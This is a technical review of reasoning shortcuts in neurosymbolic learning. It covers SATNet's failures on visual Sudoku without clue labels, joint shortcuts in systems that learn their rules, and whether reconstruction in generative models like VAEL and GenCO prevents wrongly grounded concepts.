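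Each half of the task is easy on its own. Standard networks classify MNIST digits with 99 percent accuracy, and the SATNet layer only has to learn a one-to-one matching of ten items. Chang and colleagues therefore proposed 99 percent as the pass mark. As a baseline, they replaced the SATNet layer with two ordinary network layers. This version averaged 72.1 percent over ten runs, three of which failed completely.

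SATNet's results depended heavily on the learning rate of each part. The table gives the average test accuracy at different rates, with the number of complete failures out of ten runs in brackets.

| Rate of the SATNet layer | Digit reader at 0.001 | Digit reader at 0.0001 | Digit reader at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.9% (9) | 90.0% (1) | 96.3% (0) |
| 0.0001 | 17.4% (8) | 74.6% (0) | 96.1% (0) |
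| 0.00001 | 14.8% (9) | 31.7% (5) | 72.4% (0) |

The digit reader had to learn more slowly than the SATNet layer. Chang and colleagues explain that, without leaked labels, the reader can't learn anything useful until the layer helps it. Too few clauses also caused failures. So did too many auxiliary variables, because most of the clauses then filled up with variables unrelated to the image. Switching the reader's optimiser from Adam to SGD raised accuracy to 98.6 percent. Letting the reader score each of its ten variables separately, instead of making the scores add up to 1, then raised accuracy to 99.1 percent with no failures.

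SATNet can therefore learn to recognise digits without labels for its input variables, at least in a task this simple. But none of the versions Chang and colleagues tested solved visual Sudoku.

### Visual Sudoku without clue labels

Topan and colleagues got SATNet to solve visual Sudoku without clue labels by separating two problems that the original system had to solve at once: telling the digits apart and finding out which digit is which.

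For the first, they used InfoGAN, a generative network that can group images by shape without any labels. It sorted the digits into nine groups with about 95 percent accuracy in successful runs. They then trained a smaller network to reproduce the groups. The system could now recognise that two images showed the same digit, but its label for that digit was arbitrary, so it might label every 3 as "group 7".

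The SATNet layer then learned to complete boards in terms of groups. To match groups with digits, Topan and colleagues compared the layer's answers with the solutions in the empty cells:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(−BCE(yⱼ, ŷᵢ))

Here yⱼ marks the cells where the solution has digit j, and ŷᵢ gives the layer's probability that each cell belongs to group i. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is zero when the two agree perfectly, which makes Pᵢⱼ equal to 1. A special loss is low when every group closely matches some digit. The layer got only 22.3 percent of cells right at this stage, about twice the rate of guessing, but that was enough to show which digit each group represented. The procedure then held this matching fixed and trained the whole system with the ordinary loss.

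The finished system, which includes a "proofreader" layer that adjusts the clues before they reach SATNet, solved 64.8 percent of boards and read 98.9 percent of clues correctly. With the proofreader, the version trained on leaked labels solved 67.6 percent of boards. Without it, the new method solved 62.8 percent and the leaked-label version solved 66.5 percent. The clue labels therefore added three or four percentage points once the system had another way to tell the digits apart.

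The method's later steps failed when the initial grouping was less than about 88 percent accurate, and four of ten InfoGAN runs did not reach the accuracy needed. The method also requires exactly as many groups as there are digits.

Other systems later learned to read the clues without this separate grouping step. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) describes a neural network that processes the board repeatedly and trains only on the empty cells. The paper reports that the network started to read the clues correctly at around the 85th pass through the data, about when it began to fill in the empty cells correctly. It eventually read 99.36 percent of clues correctly.

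In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) kept an explicit set of learned rules. Their network predicts a penalty for each pair of values in two cells, and a very high penalty acts as a prohibition, such as "these two cells can't both hold a 7". Training makes each cell's value likely given the others, which doesn't require a solver. An exact solver runs only at the end, to find the board with the lowest total penalty. The method allows for cells whose values it never observes, so it can train on boards without clue labels.

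Many current systems avoid the problem by reading the clues separately. The Sudoku experiments in *Casper* (2026) still use SATNet's boards, but a digit classifier reads the clues before a solver fills in the board. A layer that enforces the ban on repeated digits then corrected almost 95 percent of the classifier's errors. Topan and colleagues had already objected that the 74.7 percent ceiling was not strict, since a repeated digit in a row means that at least one clue is wrong. But SATNet could rarely use such hints. When Topan and colleagues changed one clue in each printed puzzle, SATNet solved 3.2 percent of the boards that still had a solution and none of the others.

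### Why the failure is not a reasoning shortcut

Without clue labels, SATNet got no boards right, so its failure was not a reasoning shortcut, which would have gotten the labels right. It failed because the training procedure could not find a solution, not because several solutions fit the data equally well.

If the rules of Sudoku are fixed and one digit reader is used for all cells, the task was not ambiguous, because the true answers in the empty cells rule out every deterministic shortcut. Suppose the reader takes every 3 for a 7. Some training board has a 3 as a clue and is missing the 7 in the same row. The solution puts a 7 in that empty cell, so the row would have two 7s, which the rules forbid. The same reasoning applies to any other consistent misreading, whether it swaps digits or merges them.

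The general argument assumes fixed rules, but SATNet learns its rules. It could therefore learn wrong concepts together with wrong rules that fit them, and a count of concept remappings would miss such a combination.

### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to systems of this kind in 2025. In their version, a system has two learned parts, a concept remapping α and a rule β that turns concepts into labels. The true pair is the identity and the true rule β\*. Many other pairs give the same labels, and some of them differ from the true pair only in the names of the concepts. For example, the network might map every 3 to the concept "7" and every 7 to the concept "3", while the learned rule treats "7" as a 3 and "3" as a 7. They count such a pair as having the intended meaning. To qualify, each learned concept must correspond to one true concept through a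 reversible renaming, and the rule must undo the renaming before it applies β\*.

A joint reasoning shortcut is any other pair that fits the training labels perfectly. Its concepts may be wrong, or its rule, or both. The number of deterministic ones is

Σ_(α, β) 1{β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the training data} − C

where C is the number of pairs with the intended meaning. The formula resembles the count for ordinary shortcuts, but the sum also runs over rules.

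The number of shortcuts grows quickly even in a small case. Suppose a single network reads two images, each showing a 0, 1 or 2, and the label says whether the sum is odd. All nine combinations are in the training data. With the true rule fixed, six remappings of the digits keep every label right. One is the correct mapping, and the other five are ordinary shortcuts. A system that learns its rule must also fill in a nine-entry table, one entry for each pair of predicted digits. If its network merges 0 and 2, it uses only two of its three outputs, and there are six ways to assign them. The labels then determine four entries of the table, and the other five can each be odd or even. That gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192 joint shortcuts. If the network keeps all three digits apart, the labels determine the whole table, and all six solutions have the intended meaning.

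Most of the 192 differ only in entries that the network never uses, so there are fewer kinds of possible behaviour than the count suggests. Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones for a version of this task with only the smallest digits, and these figures call for the same caution.

One of the five ordinary shortcuts swaps 0 and 2. Under the new definition it is not a shortcut, because the swap is reversible and leaves the rule for odd and even sums unchanged. It is therefore an exception to the claim in the survey by Marconato and colleagues that every ordinary shortcut is also a joint one.

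### How often systems that learn their rules go wrong

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several such systems with all ten digits. Before scoring each system, they renamed its concepts to match the true ones as closely as possible, so that a harmless difference in naming would not lower its score. When the label was the sum itself, a task without joint shortcuts, the concept bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning both recovered the rule and had concept scores of at least 98 percent, which shows that learning the rules does not by itself lead to wrong concepts.

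The results were very different when the label was only whether the sum was odd. The table gives F1 scores (in percent) and collapse, the share of unused concept values.

| System | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the true rule | 99 | 43 | 36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90 | 9 | 66 | 54 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 99 | 49 | 1 | 53 |
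| Deep Symbolic Learning | 94 | 7 | 80 | 52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 99 | 7 | 80 | 50 |

The learned rules scored about as well as guessing. Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse of 80 percent, which means they used only two of the ten digits. Two are enough if one stands for all odd digits and the other for all even digits. DeepProbLog had the true rule and still merged some digits, though less than these two systems. On Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, label scores were 99 percent but concept scores were 19 to 25 percent, with or without the true rule.

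In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues removed from the training data all pairs with an even first digit and an odd second digit. A system can label the remaining pairs correctly using a wrong rule that reduces each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracts the second from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1 − 0 = 1, and two even or two odd digits give 0. But on the removed pairs the rule gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a valid answer.

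The concept bottleneck model scored 99 percent on the kinds of pairs it had trained on and 1 percent on the kind missing from training. Adding labels for every digit raised the score on the missing kind to 40 percent. Training the rule separately on the true digits left that score at 1 percent, and doing both raised it to 97 percent. Even then, the learned rule scored only 69 percent when tested on the true digits. A system that learns its rules therefore needs more than correct concepts, which would be enough for a system with a fixed rule.

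Remedies that don't use labels helped little. Rewarding the use of more concepts and penalising poor reconstructions improved neither the concepts nor the rules. Only contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, consistently reduced the merging of concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues name SATNet as an example of a system that learns its rules, but they do not test it. They prove that removing every deterministic shortcut also removes the uncertain ones, and this theorem extends to joint shortcuts. However, their proofs of extremality do not cover SATNet's layer.

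### When renaming the digits matters

In the MNIST mapping problem, a reader that switches on exactly one input variable for each image can assign the ten digits to the ten variables in any order, and the SATNet layer can learn the matching that restores the right answer. This gives 10! = 3,628,800 perfect solutions, so neither the name of an input variable nor an accuracy of 99.1 percent shows which digit the variable stands for.

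All of these solutions have the intended meaning under Bortolotti and colleagues' definition, because each renaming is reversible and the rule undoes it. The task also has no joint shortcuts that merge digits, since two digits mapped to the same input variable would get the same answer. Anyone using the reader elsewhere could recover the names from one labelled image of each digit.

The many solutions may still make training harder. The reader and the layer must use the same renaming, but nothing in training pushes either toward a particular one until the other has begun to favor it. Topan and colleagues similarly describe symbol grounding as a problem with poor local solutions for many combinations of possible meanings. Ambiguity about names could then contribute to a failure to learn without producing a shortcut, although no experiment has isolated this effect.

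Learned rules have less freedom to undo a renaming in visual Sudoku than in the mapping problem, which has separate variables for inputs and outputs. SATNet's Sudoku layer uses the same variable for "this cell holds a 7" whether the cell is a clue or empty. If the digit classifier swaps 3s and 7s, a clue it reads as a 7 is really a 3, so it must block a 3 in the empty cells of its row. But a 7 in an empty cell must block another 7. Simple rules can't do both, because the clauses have no information about which cells are clues. A layer with enough auxiliary variables might memorise exceptions for the training boards, but it would be unlikely to solve new ones.

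The recurrent transformer's results fit this reasoning. Its training loss did not directly require the right names for the clues, yet it named 99.36 percent of them correctly. In Topan and colleagues' system, the groups could start in any of 9! orders, and the answers in the empty cells determined the matching.

Labels that only mark a finished board as valid or invalid have no such effect. As in the NeuPSL experiment, renaming all the digits doesn't change whether a board is valid. For a 9 × 9 board there are 9! = 362,880 ways to name the digits, and all but one are ordinary reasoning shortcuts if the rules are fixed. Merging digits is not possible, because every row of a valid board contains all nine digits, so a row with two of them merged would appear to contain a repeat.

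*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) includes a task of this type, with 150 valid and 150 invalid 4 × 4 boards for training. Four digits can be named in 24 ways. In *DPNL* (2026), the digit reader can assign any value from 0 to 9 to each cell, so if a 4 × 4 board uses four different digits, they can be named in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways.

| What the system learns from | Rules | Namings that fit the labels |
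|---|---|---|
| MNIST mapping, correct digit | Learned | 10! |
| Sudoku, answers in the empty cells | Fixed | 1 |
| Sudoku, valid or invalid (nine possible digits) | Fixed | 9! |

Two tasks that both go by the name of visual Sudoku therefore differ completely in their exposure to shortcuts.

### What the survey cites for SATNet

Marconato and colleagues cite two papers when they write that researchers have identified shortcuts in SATNet. One is the original SATNet paper by Wang and colleagues, which reports how many boards the system solved but doesn't examine its digit reader for shortcuts. That reader had also learned from leaked labels, so its successes could not show what happens without concept labels. The other is *Tangent Prop*, a 1991 paper by Simard and colleagues about making a neural network insensitive to chosen changes in its input. It can't contain evidence about SATNet because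 it appeared 28 years earlier.

The survey's introduction lists more relevant papers, by Chang and colleagues and by Topan and colleagues, as early observations of reasoning shortcuts. Both papers show that SATNet can fail to ground its symbols, but neither reports a SATNet system that solved its task with wrongly grounded digits. In the failed runs without clue labels, both the boards and the digits were wrong, and in the successful runs of Topan and colleagues, nearly all the digits were right.

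SATNet may well have joint shortcuts on other tasks. It learned to tell whether strings of 20 and 40 bits contained an odd number of 1s when it received the bits directly. If it had to judge whether sums of handwritten digits were odd or even, it could get every label right while treating all odd digits as one symbol and all even digits as another, as Deep Symbolic Learning apparently did. Testing this would first require a SATNet system with high label accuracy, and achieving that took careful tuning even on the mapping problem.

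In the survey, Marconato and colleagues say SATNet led them to postulate shortcuts in generative models. Because of the gap in the evidence, that suggestion has less experimental support than their wording implies.

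## Generative models: what reconstruction rules out and what is untested

In their survey, Marconato and colleagues write that shortcuts "might also affect" generative neurosymbolic models, unless training these models to reconstruct their inputs prevents it. They name two, VAEL and GenCO. Such models produce something new, such as a picture or a game level, whereas a predictor only labels an input. (The diffusion models described earlier generate concept vectors but no pictures.)

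The general argument assumes that training rewards only correct labels. A generative model doesn't meet this assumption because its training loss also depends on what it generates, so a remapping that fits every label may still have a higher loss than the correct concepts.

### How VAEL draws pictures from symbols

VAEL (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) combines probabilistic logic programming with a variational autoencoder. In an autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. A variational autoencoder also keeps the latent variables close to a standard bell curve during training, so that the decoder can later turn random numbers drawn from that curve into new images.

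VAEL splits the latent variables into two groups. A small network turns the symbolic group, z_sym, into probabilities for facts such as "the left digit is 3". A logic program computes the label from these probabilities, as in DeepProbLog, and also samples one combination of facts, such as a 3 and a 2. The decoder receives this combination and the other group, z, which should describe everything else about the image, such as the slant of the handwriting.

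Training maximises the average of

log p(x | ω, z) + log p(y | z_sym) − KL

where x is the image, y the label and ω the sampled combination of facts. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards correct labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output strays from the bell curve. For handwritten digits, Misino and colleagues gave the three terms weights of 0.1, 1 and 0.00001.

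Misino and colleagues' main dataset has 64,400 images, each showing two MNIST digits side by side and labelled with their sum. VAEL predicted 85 percent of the sums correctly. CCVAE, an autoencoder that ties its latent variables directly to the label, predicted 53 percent correctly. To test generation, the researchers had each model produce an image together with a label, then used a separate classifier to identify the two digits in the image. The digits added up to the label in 79 percent of cases for VAEL and 51 percent for CCVAE.

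This test doesn't check the concepts. If the facts are "3 and 2" and the decoder draws a 1 and a 4, the image passes because the drawn digits still add up to the label, 5. But the result shows that VAEL's decoder uses the symbols. If it ignored them and drew two random digits, the image would match the label only about 7 percent of the time.

A second dataset comes closer to testing concepts. Each image shows a 3 × 3 grid before and after the video game character Mario moves one step, and the label is the direction of the move. After training VAEL on this dataset, Misino and colleagues replaced the program with one that finds shortest paths and had VAEL draw a route from a given starting image. If VAEL had learned the directions but confused the positions, Mario would have jumped to another part of the grid. The published examples contain no such jumps, so VAEL apparently identified the positions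 correctly in those cases. Misino and colleagues give no success rate for this task.

### A shortcut that VAEL's loss allows

VAEL can be shown to have a shortcut when it is trained on sums. Given a VAEL that reads and draws every digit correctly, we can build a second model by swapping the ten outputs for the left digit with the ten for the right digit, and rewiring the decoder to draw the first symbol on the right and the second on the left. The reconstructed images and the sums stay the same, and so does the KL term, because it depends only on the encoder, which has not changed. All three loss terms are therefore equal for the two models, however the loss weights them, even though the second model assigns the left digit's value to the right digit and vice versa.

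The same symmetry implies that training should end in the swapped version as often as in the intended one. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random and independently, so the two sets of ten outputs are interchangeable before training, and neither the loss nor the optimiser distinguishes between them during training. The swap is possible because VAEL's encoder processes the whole image at once; an encoder that processes each digit separately can't learn it.

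In an appendix, Misino and colleagues warn that VAEL may swap the pairs (3, 2) and (2, 3), which would spoil subtraction and powers, where the order matters. They therefore added digit labels for 100 training images, one for each possible pair. The published images for the new operations look right, but because VAEL was trained with these labels, the results don't show what it would learn from sums alone. They also did not report how often the swap happened without the labels.

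### What reconstruction excludes

Reconstruction rules out remappings that merge concepts but not those that only rename or rearrange them, because a decoder can compensate as long as different inputs get different symbols. If the encoder maps every 4, and nothing else, to "3", the decoder can learn to draw a 4 whenever it receives a "3". If the encoder maps both 4s and 7s to "3", the symbol no longer determines which digit to draw.

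Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, calculated how reconstruction changes the shortcut count. For n combinations of concepts that share a label, labels alone allow nⁿ remappings. With perfect reconstruction, no two combinations can map to the same one, so the first has n options, the next has n − 1, and so on, which gives n! remappings. The table applies both formulas to tasks whose training data contain every combination.

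| Task | Shortcuts from labels alone | Shortcuts with perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Red light or pedestrian | 26 | 5 |
| XOR of two bits | 15 | 3 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,535 | 575 |
| Sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ |

The three shortcuts that remain for two bits swap the equal pairs (00 and 11), swap the unequal pairs (01 and 10), or do both. In the driving task, reconstruction rules out a car that reports "red light, no pedestrian" for both red lights and pedestrians, but not one that always labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians.

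Marconato, Teso and Passerini also trained a small encoder and decoder on the XOR of three bits. With the reconstruction term, the model predicted the labels and rebuilt its input, but its concepts were still wrong. This is some evidence for the conjecture about generative models, since the training loss had the same two main parts as VAEL's. However, the network received bits instead of pictures and generated nothing new. The researchers also show only a single example and don't report how often this outcome occurred.

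Reconstruction reduces the number of concept labels needed to remove ambiguity. For three bits, a developer using labels alone must label the concepts of all eight combinations. With perfect reconstruction, six are enough, three for each value of the XOR, because the last combination in each group can only map to the one remaining concept assignment in that group.

### One decoder for two digits

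Whether reconstruction excludes a given shortcut also depends on what the decoder receives. The survey by Marconato and colleagues gives an example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The mapping from the start of this report, which reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, is one-to-one, so no decoder can rule it out. Another mapping, which reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, also gets both sums right, but it merges 5 and 2. According to the survey, reconstruction excludes this mapping because the decoder would have to produce two different digits from the symbol "4".

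That is true if the decoder draws each digit from its own symbol. A decoder that receives both symbols can use one to interpret the other. It gets "5 and 4" for the first example and "1 and 4" for the second, so it can learn to draw a 5 in the first case and a 2 in the second. The result that Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 allows this, because it rules out merging only for whole combinations of concepts that occur in the training data.

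The difference can be counted when one network reads each digit separately. The table assumes that the decoder has no other information about the digits and that MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd contain each training pair in both orders.

| Task | Labels alone | Decoder sees both symbols | Each digit drawn from its own symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 | 59 | 59 | 35 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 1 | 0 |
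| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A decoder that receives both symbols rules out no reasoning shortcuts for the two sums in the first row. The symbols always add up to 9 in one example and 5 in the other, so the decoder can distinguish the examples.

VAEL's decoder receives both symbols, as did the decoder in the 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd. With reconstruction alone, the Semantic Loss model in those experiments still got nearly all the labels right and nearly all the digits wrong. Two of the three shortcuts in the table's third row assign the wrong value to every digit, which would explain this result.

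The third reads all odd digits correctly but reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 4, 6, 8, 2 and 4, respectively. Marconato and colleagues report that a Logic Tensor Network trained with both reconstruction and an entropy term also read the odd digits correctly and the even digits incorrectly.

### Style variables can carry the digit

All these counts assume that the identity of each digit reaches the decoder through the symbols. But two handwritten 3s look different, so a decoder needs extra information to rebuild an image accurately. Both VAEL and the 2023 experiments supply it through unlabelled continuous style variables. Marconato and colleagues explicitly assume in their theorem that content and style stay separate, but nothing in the training loss requires this.

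In a task that computes the XOR of two handwritten bits, the encoder could output the symbols (0, 0) for both equal pairs and (0, 1) for both unequal pairs, and use one style variable to record which of the two pairs the image shows. The label would be right and the decoder could rebuild the image perfectly, even though the symbols merge different pairs. With enough capacity in the style variables, all 15 shortcuts become possible again.

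VAEL's KL term penalizes storing information in the style variables, but it applies to the symbolic variables too, so it does not clearly favor the symbols. For the digit images, its weight was also 10,000 times smaller than the reconstruction term's. The eight style variables could easily have held the identities of two digits.

VAEL's generated images could match their labels even if the style variables carried part of the digits' identity. Suppose the symbols determined only the sum, and the style variables chose among the pairs of digits with that sum. An image labelled 5 might then show a 1 and a 4 or a 2 and a 3, depending on the random style, and the digits would always add up correctly. One could test for this by keeping the symbols fixed and varying the style. If the digits change, the style variables carry part of their identity.

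### Small concepts in large pictures

In a picture with a lot of background, the important concept may barely affect the reconstruction loss. On the Mario images, CCVAE predicted every direction correctly, but its pictures contained only the background and no character. Its reconstruction loss was still less than 2 percent higher than VAEL's.

A distant pedestrian takes up a similarly small part of a dashcam frame. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their survey that reconstruction is impractical for such scenes without additional information, such as boxes drawn around the objects. Andolfi and Giunchiglia similarly write that reconstruction works only in limited settings and fails on harder tasks such as those in rsbench. A generative model of street scenes could therefore draw convincing streets even though reconstruction does little to constrain its concept of a pedestrian.

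### What a shortcut would mean in GenCO

GenCO serves a different purpose. Ferber, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2023), in *GenCO*, wanted to generate many different designs that all obey hard rules, such as game levels that a player can finish. A neural network turns random noise into a set of numbers, c, and a solver turns c into a design that is certain to obey the rules. For example, c can hold the costs in an optimisation problem, and the solver returns the cheapest permitted solution. Training minimises

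L(all designs) + γ · Σ D(each design)

L measures how far the designs as a group differ from real examples, D measures the quality of each design, and γ sets the balance between them. Because the solver runs during training, the network learns from designs that already obey the rules. Ferber and colleagues point out that VAEL does not guarantee that its outputs obey the rules.

GenCO was tested on three tasks. It generated 1,000 new levels of the game Zelda from 50 existing ones, and 99.5 percent were unique, compared with 52 percent for an earlier method that repaired broken levels after generating them. For maps of the game Warcraft, the average cost of crossing was 24.0 with GenCO and 36.5 with an ordinary generator. Every design it generated for small devices that steer light was unique and met the physical specification.

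None of these experiments measured concept accuracy, and it's hard to see how they could have. A reasoning shortcut mislabels an input's true concepts, but GenCO generates designs from noise, which has no true concepts. The numbers in c don't stand for named properties either. For the light-steering devices, an encoder compresses existing designs during training, but no one assigns meanings to its codes.

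The Zelda training levels label every tile by type, such as wall, key or enemy, so GenCO never has to work out which tile is a key. A level is valid if the player can collect the key and then reach the exit. If every move can be reversed, swapping the player and the exit leaves a valid level valid. A version that learned from screenshots, and learned to name tiles only from whether levels were valid, could therefore confuse the player with the exit.

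GenCO can still find unintended solutions. When Ferber and colleagues raised γ to 0.01 in the Warcraft task, the generator produced blank maps, which have zero traversal cost. This is closer to vacuous satisfaction than to a reasoning shortcut, because it was obvious from the usual measures that the maps no longer resembled real ones at all.

The generator could also fail less obviously in the same task. A fixed network estimates the cost of each terrain from the picture, so the generator might learn to draw mountains that this network misclassifies as grassland. The reported crossing costs would not reveal the error because they depend on the network's estimates. But this failure would come from a weakness in the pretrained image classifier, not from ambiguity in the rules. The survey's conjecture therefore fits VAEL much better than GenCO.

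### How to test a generative model directly

A direct test would train a generative model on an ambiguous task, request images by concept, and compare the generated images with the request. MNIST-Half is a good choice because its shortcuts are few and known. The model would receive images and sums but no digit labels, and one network would process each digit separately, so that swapping left and right could not affect the result. The test should count only runs in which the model predicts nearly all sums correctly and reconstructs its inputs well.

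VAEL's program already accepts facts as conditions, so a user could request "the left digit is 2 and the right digit is 3". For each request, the model would generate many images with random styles, and a classifier trained on labelled digits would identify the digits in them. The results would go in a table of requested digits against generated digits. A model that had learned the intended concepts would generate the digits requested. If it had instead learned the one shortcut that a shared decoder does not rule out, a request for a 4 and a 1 would produce a 2 and a 3.

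Under that shortcut, the encoder never outputs "2 and 3" for a training image, so the decoder is not trained on that pair and might draw anything. The experimenter should therefore run labelled images through the encoder as well and record which symbols it outputs. This would distinguish symbols with a consistent but wrong meaning from a pair the decoder was never trained on.

The comparison needs several versions of the model with the same encoder and program:

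| Version | Shortcuts possible on MNIST-Half |
|---|---|
| No decoder | 2 |
| Decoder sees both symbols, no style variables | 1 |
| Each digit drawn from its own symbol, no style variables | 0 |
| Each digit drawn from its own symbol, with style variables | Up to 2 |

Without style variables, the decoder can draw only an average 3, but that still matches a real 3 better than a blend of a 3 and a 1 would. If the first version learned shortcuts and the third learned the right digits, reconstruction would have prevented shortcuts in practice as well as in theory. If shortcuts then returned in the fourth version, the style variables would be the likely cause. Varying the style while keeping the request fixed would confirm this.

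Each version would need at least 30 successful runs, because fewer would leave its true shortcut rate too uncertain for a comparison.
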